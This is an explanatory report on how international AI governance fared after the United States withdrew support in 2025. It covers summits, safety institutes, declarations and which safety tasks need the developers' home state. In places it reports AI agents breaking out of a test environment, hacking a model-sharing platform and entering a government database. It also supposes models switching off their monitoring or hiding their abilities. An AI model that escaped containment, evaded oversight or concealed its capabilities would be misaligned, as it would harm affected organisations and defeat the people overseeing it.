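# International AI governance without United States support after 2025

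## How governments coordinated on AI before 2025, and what the United States contributed

International AI governance consists of the agreements, institutions and shared practices through which governments try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. Much of it dates from 2023 and 2024, and the United States contributed to most of that work by hosting meetings, sponsoring texts and lending experts. In February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the closing declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) reports that more than 60 countries endorsed it, including China and India. The United States has since opposed global governance of AI, although most of the companies that build the most advanced systems are American. Whether other governments can continue without it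 depends in large part on what it had contributed and on how strong the existing arrangements were, which was less than the number of summits suggests.

### Frontier models and the worries about them

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training, in which computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model gets good at predicting its data. Programmers don't specify what the finished model will be able to do. Anyone with a copy of the weights has the model. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

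Governments worry that people will misuse AI models or lose control of them. Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union put both worries in writing at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Their statement, which appears in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), describes severe risks from models that could meaningfully help non-state actors make or acquire chemical or biological weapons. It also describes severe risks from models that could evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

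A government that wants to know whether a particular model has dangerous abilities has to test it, because even the developer cannot fully predict what it can do. Pre-deployment testing means evaluating a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release. Much of it is red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to get the model to help with, for example, a pathogen or a break-in to a computer network. Testing before release matters most when a company plans to publish the model's weights, because users can then remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

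### Declarations, standards, laws and treaties

A declaration is a political statement, so a government that signs one and ignores it risks some embarrassment but breaks no law. UN General Assembly resolutions on AI work in much the same way.

A technical standard describes how to do something, such as how to run a test so that two laboratories get comparable results. It binds nobody until a law or contract refers to it, though companies often follow standards because their customers expect it.

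A state can enforce its domestic law against anyone within its jurisdiction, which can include foreign firms that sell there. The main example for AI is the European Union's AI Act, which won final approval in May 2024. In the United States, a president can also issue an executive order, which directs federal agencies under existing presidential powers. An order can impose binding duties on companies, but the next president can revoke it by signing a new order.

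A treaty legally binds only the states that ratify it, and only after it enters into force, usually once a set number have ratified. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted the first binding international agreement on AI in May 2024, according to a law journal's note, *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024). The same note contrasts that treaty and the AI Act with a "dizzying array" of non-binding frameworks. Nearly everything described in the next few paragraphs is non-binding.

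### The arrangements of 2023 and 2024

The oldest of them is a set of AI principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, adopted in 2019 and revised in May 2024. By then, 47 governments and other parties had adhered to the principles, including nine from outside the organisation. In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, added guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. This work, done under Japan's presidency, is called the Hiroshima process. Natorski points out that the G7 left each jurisdiction free to apply the code in its own way. The G7 later opened a Friends Group, which 54 states and the European Union had joined by mid-2025.

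Neither text was mainly about catastrophic risk. Governments took up that subject in November 2023, when Britain invited them to Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union joined *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and resolved to study the risks together and develop policies suited to their own circumstances.

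On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the European Union, without China, met with AI companies to discuss testing. Every company there was American or American-owned except Mistral AI, of France. *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's chair's summary of that session, describes a plan in which each government would ensure that outside experts evaluated the frontier models developed in its own country, before and after release. It would then share the results, where it safely could, with the countries where people would use the models. Since most frontier developers were American, the plan gave most of this work to the US government.

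Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, whatever its official name. The United States announced its own at the same event, as Privacy Laws & Business reported in *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023).

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which the United States had drafted. It passed without a vote and with more than 120 co-sponsors (Mishra, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, 2024), including China (DW, *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution*, 2024). The resolution covers only civilian AI and ties safety to economic development in poorer countries. It creates no rules and starts no process for drafting them.

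At the Seoul summit in May, leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed a declaration and stated their intention to link their safety institutes. Ministers issued a statement on severe risks the next day. China signed neither document. The network of institutes first met in San Francisco that November, three months before the Paris summit. Its members were nine countries and the European Union, and the American institute chaired it. Gina Raimondo, then the US Commerce Secretary, told the delegates that advancing AI as quickly as possible, "just because we can", was not the smart thing to do, TIME reported.

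### What Washington supplied

Legal authority over AI developers was the US contribution that other states would find hardest to copy. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. He told the Commerce Department to require any company developing a potentially dangerous general-purpose model to report its training plans, how it protected the model weights, and the results of its red-teaming.

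Until the department set a better threshold, the reporting duty covered any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report. A cluster of that minimum size, running at full capacity, would need a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Biden also ordered the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines, which could extend the reach of American law to some training by foreigners.

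The order gave officials only a modest power, since they had a right to information but could not stop a release. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) announced a Commerce Department draft rule that would have made regular reporting permanent. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), while the rule was still a draft, and it never took effect.

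The United States also supplied experts who could test AI models. Its safety institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024) announced the agreements. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart on its feedback to the companies. That November it set up a taskforce with experts from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Security Agency, among others. Few governments have this kind of knowledge. For example, to judge a model's advice on a nuclear device, an evaluator needs access to people who know how such devices work, and most states have no such people.

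Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the processors on which developers train frontier models, and since October 2022 Washington has restricted exports to China of the best chips and the tools for making them. Much of the world's computing also happens in the United States, which has almost half of all data centres by number and attracts the largest share of elite AI researchers, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026). Control of chips lets a government decide, in principle, who can train a frontier model, but the Seoul ministers mentioned chips only once, in a paragraph about saving energy. Washington used its control for its own purposes, mainly against China, and never to support the joint safety work.

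Governments and foundations made small pledges for the San Francisco meeting, totaling more than $11 million for research on AI-generated fakes and related harms (NIST, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, 2024). The American government's share was $3.8 million, which any mid-sized government could cover. All of it was to be provided through the American foreign aid agency for work in partner countries. South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years, and the Knight Foundation, a private American charity, contributed $3 million.

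American diplomatic influence is harder to measure. A US draft resolution at the UN drew more than 120 co-sponsors, and a US declaration on the military use of AI grew from 47 endorsing states in 2023 to 58 by the end of 2024. But China could also gather broad support. In July 2024 it sponsored a UN resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which also passed without a vote and with American support. Each resolution led to a group of supporting states. The group led by the United States and Morocco had about 70 participants, by Natorski's count, and the one led by China and Zambia had about 80.

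American participation also required concessions. An official told Natorski in an interview that the chair of the OECD talks steered them towards a text the United States could accept. During the Council of Europe negotiations, the states closed the most sensitive stage to civil-society observers at American request. Without the United States, the other governments lose a powerful sponsor but no longer have to write texts that it will accept.

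### How much of it was voluntary

The United States did not pull down a working international regime in 2025, because none existed. In their mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) listed four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. They introduced each with "we plan" and qualified each with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

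Its first joint test was a pilot. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had already published. They looked at general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and how often the model made up claims that its source material did not support. They did not test for risks from weapons or loss of control. The most useful finding, reported by NIST, was that small differences in how each team ran a test could change the result. Institutes have to solve that problem before they can rely on each other's results, and in November 2024 they had only begun.

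Access to models also depended on developers' voluntary cooperation. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the British institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to do so, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Britain had no law to compel them. The American institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic a few months later, but those were also voluntary. The safety commitments that 16 companies made at Seoul carried no penalty for breaking them.

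In 2025 the United States ended a short-lived reporting duty and withdrew its active support. It was the one government that could have turned the promises into obligations for most frontier developers. The loss of its support is the larger of the two, though it might never have imposed those obligations. Governments that want to continue need to work out which American contributions they can replace: legal authority, testers, chips, money or diplomatic weight.

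## What the United States refused, and what it still takes part in

Since early 2025, American officials have repeatedly said they reject global governance of AI. Over the same period they have also attended AI summits, signed a summit declaration, spoken in the UN Security Council and negotiated with China about AI incidents. So "without American support" can mean several things, and what other governments can do depends on which one applies.

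### Degrees of non-support

The mildest way to withhold support is to join the negotiations and weaken the text. The Biden administration did this with the Council of Europe's AI treaty, where it wanted to keep private companies out of scope. The final wording lets each country either apply the treaty's obligations to companies or deal with companies through other measures. The United States signed in September 2024, so the other governments got its signature in exchange for a weaker treaty.

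A government can also decline to sign. The others then keep the wording they wanted but lose that government's backing, as happened in Paris.

Voting against a proposal goes further, because the state uses its seat to oppose the work. The effect of opposition depends on the body's rules. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so when the United States voted in February 2026 against the list of scientists for a new UN panel on AI, it lost and the panel went ahead. The OECD, the G7 and the G20 work by consensus, so one firm objection can stop a text.

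In July 2025 the United States announced that it would leave UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, which had adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. When the United States withdraws at the end of December 2026, UNESCO will lose its dues and experts. Its stated reasons were mostly about cultural politics and the Middle East, so AI work can lose American support because of disputes over other issues.

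Finally, a state can penalise others for going ahead. In the clearest recent example, members of the International Maritime Organization, another UN agency, met in October 2025 to adopt a charge on ships' carbon emissions. The United States threatened supporters of the plan with visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions, and the members voted to put off the decision for a year. A state that merely stays away leaves the others free to act at their own expense. Penalties add to that expense and can deter governments even when they have the votes to proceed.

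A state can do several of these things at once in different places, and the United States does.

### What the Paris declaration contained

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The closing declaration had 60 signatories in the version that the Prime Minister of Canada published. Fifty-eight were states, among them China, India, Japan and Ukraine, and the others were the European Union and the African Union Commission. (Natorski's count of more than 60 probably includes later signatures.)

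The Paris AI summit statement had no legal force. The EU's member states treated it as a non-binding instrument, and all of them had voted to endorse it by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). The wording was therefore probably settled before the leaders met.

Most of the declaration is about spreading the benefits of AI. The signatories set six priorities:

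- wider access to AI
- AI that is open, inclusive, ethical and safe
- innovation without market concentration
- good effects on jobs
- environmental sustainability
- better coordination of international governance

They welcomed a new platform to support AI projects in the public interest, an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and a planned network of observatories to study AI's effects on work.

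The statement gives frontier risks very little space. Its signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on risks to "information integrity", roughly the problem of false and manipulated content. The statement does not mention pre-deployment testing, the network of safety institutes, or the risks from weapons and loss of control that ministers had described in Seoul.

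That omission angered the people most concerned about catastrophic risk. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety prepared for the summit, said leaders had missed an opportunity to take major risks seriously. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called the summit a missed opportunity. If they were right, the American refusal did rather little harm to AI safety coordination, since signing committed nobody to test a model or report an accident.

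In one passage that did have consequences, the signatories reaffirmed their commitment to start two UN bodies, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Governments had already agreed to both in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN text. A government that objected to new UN institutions for AI had a real reason not to sign.

### Vance's argument

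Vice President JD Vance spoke on the second day. His speech lasted about fifteen and a half minutes, according to Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), and was mostly an argument about regulation. He did not discuss the wording of the declaration, so his reasons for rejecting it are partly inferred.

Vance said that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He argued that American AI should remain the standard that other countries adopt, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said that AI systems had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship, and that the technology should create jobs for American workers. He told the leaders that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's transcript, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*.

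Vance also said the United States would not accept foreign governments putting more pressure on American technology companies, and he criticised the EU's rules on online platforms and data protection. He warned countries that buying cheap technology from authoritarian states would give those states a hold over the buyers' information systems. He did not name China, but his audience almost certainly understood that he meant it.

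The speech left more room for cooperation than its reputation suggests. Vance said that concerns about safety did not disappear, and he asked for international regulatory regimes that would foster AI instead of strangling it. His supporters saw the speech as a clearer break. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, praised it as a rejection of European precaution and a defence of "permissionless innovation". Under permissionless innovation, people may build and sell a new technology without asking first, and governments step in when a harm appears, whereas a precautionary regulator wants evidence of safety beforehand.

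### Why Britain refused

Britain's official reasons were different. A government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but found it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions of national security. Asked whether Britain was following the United States, Downing Street said it was not aware of the American reasons. Britain did sign separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity.

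Britain's complaint described the text fairly. The text does not contain the words "national security", and its signatories promised more dialogue on governance without saying who would decide what. Officially, Britain wanted more substance on security, while Vance's speech suggested that the United States wanted less regulation. A redraft that satisfied Britain might well have appealed even less to the United States.

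Many observers still suspected that Britain wanted to please the new administration. Britain's later conduct gives the suspicion some support, because in February 2026 it signed the New Delhi declaration, which covers neither national security nor governance. By September its government had changed course and was campaigning for a single set of global AI standards.

### From the AI Action Plan to New Delhi

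The White House set out its AI policy in July 2025 in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which includes a short passage on international bodies such as the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the G20. The administration said that it supported like-minded countries working together, but complained that too many of these efforts had promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies that wanted to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Under the plan, the United States would stay in these bodies and use its position to push for innovation and counter authoritarian influence.

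The plan also kept some of the safety work described earlier. Under the plan, the American AI safety institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The institute was still a member of the international network of institutes when the network dropped "safety" from its name that December.

The United States used harsher language at the UN. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) records a three-hour Security Council debate on AI on 24 September 2025, in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, spoke for less than five minutes. He rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI, and he listed existential risk, climate and social equity among the ideological fixations that he said stood in the way of progress. The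 Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic account, took his message to be that the UN would not dictate American policy. A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with the help of an AI verification system. The administration objected to other governments having authority over American AI, but not to an international project under American leadership.

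The United States and Britain both signed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, alongside China, Russia and Iran. Fortune (2026) reported that the declaration came out late on a Saturday, a day later than the organisers had expected, with 88 countries and organisations behind it. The final list from India's Ministry of External Affairs has 92 names: 90 states, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. During the summit, Kratsios repeated that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

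### Why Washington could sign one text and not the other

Neither declaration was binding, so legal force cannot explain the different American responses. The vocabulary is a better guide.

| | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsers | 60 | 92 |
| Signed by the United States and Britain | No | Yes |
| Uses of "governance" | 5 | 0 |
| Uses of "safety" | 4 | 0 |
| Uses of "human rights" | 3 | 0 |
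| Uses of "sustainable" | 6 | 0 |
| References to the UN General Assembly | 2 | 0 |
| Uses of "voluntary" | 1 | 10 |

Word counts are a crude measure, but here they match what the two groups of signatories agreed to. In Paris, they committed to starting new UN bodies and aligning governance efforts. In New Delhi, they mostly "took note" of items, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging something without approving it. These items included a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI, and guidance on retraining workers. The drafters labelled nearly all of these items voluntary.

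Even the passage on security fits the American position. The signatories recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policy frameworks that enable innovation. They also promised to respect national sovereignty and dropped the Paris language about market concentration, which the United States was unlikely to welcome because it wants its own companies to lead the market.

The available drafts do not prove that Washington watered the text down. A version dated 10 February, nine days before the gathering, appears in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) and is almost word for word the same as the final text. The voluntary wording was already in place by then, but it is unclear from the draft who chose it. India may have wanted a text that everyone could sign, and Russia and Iran may have disliked the Paris language on human rights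 as much as the White House disliked its language on governance.

The thinner text in New Delhi attracted more signatories than the one in Paris. Of the 58 states that signed in Paris, 51 signed again in New Delhi, and another 39 joined them. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, described the result as a notable change in tone and priorities from the earlier summits. The text contained almost nothing on AI safety coordination. The two cases most plausibly suggest that the administration will sign a statement on AI if nothing in it could grow into an institution with a say over American companies. But two cases are limited evidence, and the administration may also have wanted good relations with the host.

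### September 2026

By the next General Assembly, AI had become a main subject of world politics. Speakers raised it in 128 of 194 statements, compared with five speakers four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). This was partly because of a serious accident in July, when a group of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 12 September Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to slow the pace of improvement, and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly supported the call.

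On 22 September, President Trump said that the United States rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, which he now wanted people to call superintelligence. He likened those who warn about AI to those who warn about global warming, according to *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026). He also said he would not stifle the growth of something that would be bigger than the industrial revolution (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

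The next day France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Altman and Amodei both asked governments for safeguards. Amodei wanted countries to agree that AI must not help build biological weapons, work out how to verify what models can do, and set common standards for testing. Kratsios answered that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with a new global governance structure (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He told allies that the United States wanted them to share in the benefits.

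Kratsios also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His warning implies that the administration accepts the dialogue itself. That same week, it was talking to China about a channel for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents.

The United States had also offered an alternative. In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg had presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on the supply chains for chips and AI. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), he argued that countries should stop trying to build every layer of the technology themselves and aim for "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to the next breakthroughs. In practice, partners would gain a place in a supply chain led by American companies, but in his reported remarks Helberg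 didn't offer them a say over how those companies test their models.

Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, called the White House and its allies lonely and noted that even Xi Jinping's position contrasted with Trump's. That seems right about tone, but the evidence is more mixed on binding commitments. Before the Assembly, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. China did not support the call, and the great majority of UN members were not among the countries that issued it. Many governments that dislike Trump's language have yet to accept binding commitments themselves.

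### The American case and its critics

The main argument of Vance's speech was that regulation slows useful technology, and Helberg made the same point when he said that governments should see AI as an opportunity and not as something to restrict. The reasoning is that nobody can foresee the best uses of a new technology, so a rule written early will block some of them, and the people who would have benefited will never find out. Vance added that large companies often welcome rules because small rivals can't afford to comply. His side can use this point to answer Altman and Amodei when they ask for oversight.

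But most of the proposals at issue are much narrower than the rules Vance criticised. Common testing standards or a duty to report accidents would apply to the few developers that train frontier models. The reporting duty that Trump rescinded in 2025 applied only to models above a very high computing threshold. How much such measures burden developers depends on their design, so a general argument against heavy regulation does not show that they would be too heavy. Accidents can also slow an industry down, because if an AI agent causes a disaster, the laws that follow may be far harsher than anything proposed in Paris.

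The American worry that a body created for testing would gradually take on other tasks has some basis. The short declaration signed in Paris covered labour markets, energy use and market concentration as well as safety and the new UN bodies.

**Rivals can capture global bodies.** The concern is mainly China. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that Chinese diplomats are using UN meetings on AI governance to undermine the American position. China's group of supporting states at the UN was already slightly larger than the American one in 2024. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) observed that Beijing does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. A sceptic in Washington would say that China expects to do well there.

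But if China can win support for its standards while American diplomats are present, it will presumably win more after they leave. The AI Action Plan reflects this concern by directing officials to counter Chinese influence from inside international bodies. The fear of Chinese capture supports caution about large UN bodies, especially those that set technical standards, but it gives much less reason to avoid a small group of democracies that test models together. China was never a member of the original network of safety institutes, and the Council of Europe's treaty was not a Chinese project.

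One argument holds that American leadership is itself a safeguard. Someone will build the most powerful AI systems, it says, and the world is safer if Americans do, because their lead keeps authoritarian governments from setting the terms and gives them time to be careful. Vance expressed the political part of this argument when he promised that American AI would not become a tool of censorship. Trump has gone further. Roytburg reports that in a post after Amodei's essay, Trump called the existential threat a hoax and said that the only safeguard AI needed was a president with a high IQ.

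The best objection is that a lead over China does nothing to make AI systems controllable. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were American. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government database of health statistics, so American leadership did not protect Australia from an American developer's system. A lead allows time for caution only if the leading country is willing to give up some of that lead, and Trump has said that he won't slow down.

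The administration has power over American AI developers. In the same post, Trump boasted of "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and his government has used some of that power. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the administration held up the release of the company's Mythos model. So his government accepts state control of AI when the United States exercises it. Other governments can reasonably reply that this power is discretionary. They can't see how officials use it, and the next decision may have more to do with a quarrel between a president and a company than with the safety of people abroad.

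Together, the three premises do not fully justify the policy built on them. They make a decent case against a powerful global regulator, which hardly anyone has proposed in detail, but they do not explain why the United States should refuse shared tests or incident reports with friendly countries. It has not entirely refused these.

### The position in late 2026

"Declining to sign" described the United States well in February 2025, but it no longer does. Washington has since signed a declaration that placed no obligations on it, and has voted against a UN body that it could have ignored.

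The United States has only partly withdrawn. It has kept an institute that tests frontier models and, despite its departure from UNESCO, still sits in the Security Council, the G7, the G20 and the OECD. It has threatened tariffs over European digital rules, which cost American companies money, but has so far shown little interest in punishing governments for testing models together or for attending a UN dialogue.

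"Voting against" is therefore the best single description of the US position. The United States openly opposes from inside the institutions, and cooperates where it sets the terms. For other governments this is in some ways more awkward than if it were absent. In the General Assembly they can outvote the United States and carry on. In the G7 and the G20 they need its consent, and the text agreed in New Delhi suggests what kind of text it will accept. If they instead write binding rules for American companies, they risk retaliation.

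## Which safety tasks require the state where the developers are based

American opposition rules out some kinds of AI safety coordination and barely affects others. A government needs good researchers to develop a better test for deception in AI models, but it needs permission from the United States government, or at least from the owner, to inspect a data centre in Tennessee. Most of the tasks governments argue about fall between these two.

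Governments do AI safety work with some mix of four resources. They need people who understand the models and the dangers. They may have a developer's consent to share a model or information about it. A large market gives them power over firms that want to sell there, and territorial jurisdiction gives them authority over the people, buildings and machines inside their borders. Jurisdiction is the strongest of the four, because a regulator can fine a foreign company or ban its products, but only the state where the company has its offices can send police into them.

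### Six tasks

| Task | What it needs | Who has it | Possible without Washington? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared science | Knowledge, some access to models | Researchers in many countries; developers | Mostly |
| Common standards | Knowledge, and enough users | Testing institutes, standards bodies, large markets | Mostly |
| Incident reporting | Company consent or market power | Developers, large markets, victims | Partly |
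| Testing before release | Knowledge, plus consent or market power | A few institutes, developers, large markets | For models that companies sell abroad |
| Inspection of training and internal use | Territorial jurisdiction, or consent | Mainly the United States and China | Not at American sites, unless the company agrees |
| Limits on development | Jurisdiction in every state with enough computing | Mainly the United States and China | No, though others could slow things down |

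Shared science is the easiest task to continue. Anyone can study a model with published weights, such as DeepSeek-R1 from China or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The newest closed models are harder to study because outside researchers see only what the developer shows them.

Common standards require little more than agreement among the people who run the tests. Testers in Britain, Singapore and Japan can agree among themselves on how to get comparable results, which the institutes' 2024 pilot showed to be a problem. But developers would rather follow one standard than two, and if the American institute writes its own, most will probably use that one.

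How well a government can enforce incident reporting depends largely on where the evidence is. If an AI system damages a hospital's network, the hospital knows, and its own government can order it to report the incident. If a model tries to switch off its monitoring during training, perhaps only a few of the developer's staff know. A foreign government can demand reports of such incidents as a condition of sale, but it is unlikely to notice that a company left one out unless an employee talks.

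Testing before release requires access to the model and testers who know what to look for. So far, developers have mostly given access voluntarily, as they have to the British institute. Inspection goes further, because inspectors would check what a developer does with its computers and unreleased models by reading logs, interviewing staff and perhaps attaching equipment to chips. To limit development, for example with a cap on the computing used to train one model, officials need all of that and the authority to stop a training run.

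### Barrett's kinds of public good

A global public good benefits every country, and nobody can exclude a country from the benefit. In *Why cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett sorts these goods by whose contribution decides the result. Some depend on a single best effort. If one state deflects an asteroid, it saves everyone, even without help. Some depend on the weakest link. Polio, for example, can spread again from the last country that fails to vaccinate. Others depend on the total effort of all states. Limiting climate change is the usual example, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from.

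Barrett treats two further problems separately: mutual restraint, in which states agree on what not to do, and coordination on global standards. In a 2007 talk, Barrett used international time as an example of coordination. Once most countries keep the same system of time zones, the rest gain by joining, so nobody has to force them.

Shared science on AI safety is close to what Barrett calls a single best effort, a good that one state could supply alone. If a laboratory in Toronto works out how to detect a model that hides its abilities, every other institute can use the method, even if the United States contributes nothing. But such a good may never get enough money, because each government would prefer that another one paid.

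Common testing standards resemble international time, in that countries benefit from using the same ones. Incident reporting seems to depend more on countries' total effort, since each report adds to what everyone knows, but the reports vary widely in value. A hundred reports from countries that only use AI may be less informative than one from inside a frontier developer.

Inspection and limits depend on the weakest link, but AI fits Barrett's scheme badly because a limit on frontier training doesn't need every country, as polio eradication does. It needs only the countries that have the chips and engineers to break it. Very few do at present, so a refusal by Luxembourg, for example, would have little effect. The number of countries needed grows over time, because better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from less computing.

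No country profits from keeping polio, but the last country still training frontier models would gain money and military power from everyone else's restraint. States therefore also have a motive to stay out of limits on AI. In that respect the limits are more like arms control, so Barrett's category of mutual restraint describes them better than the weakest link does.

Testing a model before release in one country protects people elsewhere only in some cases. If a developer sells the same model everywhere, a single competent institute can find a flaw, and the repair protects all users. If a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model without testing it, careful testing in other countries doesn't help much. Access to a model is not a public good, because a company or a government can exclude whomever it likes.

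### Where the developers and the computers are

In an August 2026 chart by Poleg, based on figures from the research group Epoch AI, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing used to train frontier models. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI computing since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18% for all other countries.

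Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta just under 1 million and SpaceXAI 615,000. The estimates are uncertain, and DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

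All five belong to American companies. Google DeepMind is based in London, so Britain has jurisdiction over many of its researchers, but not over most of the computers they use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies. This leaves control in the United States, because five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

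In November 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compared one of the largest Chinese sites with the largest American one. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on satellite images of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to work out how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips filled the buildings. They estimated that the campus had about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000.

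SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing capacity as Huawei's Horinger campus in China. Cottier and Bye think that two other Chinese sites probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it, so using either of them instead would give a similar ratio. Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity of any American site, but Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks it second by power, with 946 megawatts against 1,037 at a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Horinger at 170 megawatts and projects that it will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

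*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, rates China and the advanced democracies as level on AI models but calls the democracies dominant in chips and cloud computing. China therefore matters more to any safety agreement than its share of the world's chips suggests. Almost no other country hosts frontier training runs.

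### A testing law everywhere except the United States

Suppose every country except the United States passed and enforced the same law, which barred anyone from selling a frontier model to that country's residents until a recognised institute had tested the model for dangerous abilities.

The law would cover a great deal because few developers would give up foreign sales to avoid a test. OpenAI alone has around a billion users worldwide, and about 96% of the world's people live outside the United States. A developer that normally sells one model everywhere would also have little reason to build a worse version for Americans. If testers in Tokyo found that the model gave useful help with a pathogen and the company fixed the model, people in Texas would be safer too.

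But the duty to test begins when a model is sold. A developer can finish a stronger model and use it only internally for months, to write software or do AI research. Foreign institutes have no right to see the model during that time because it hasn't been sold abroad. Meanwhile, spies could steal the weights, or the model could misbehave in ways its developer misses. Harm can cross borders even if nothing has been sold, as it did in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test.

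The developer could also sell the model at home and withhold it from countries with strict rules. Those countries would avoid the risks of using it but not the risk that someone else uses it against them. A criminal with an American account could still attack a German hospital, and the hospital's security staff would have to defend it with weaker tools. In cybersecurity, at least, a country could be worse off without the model than with an untested one.

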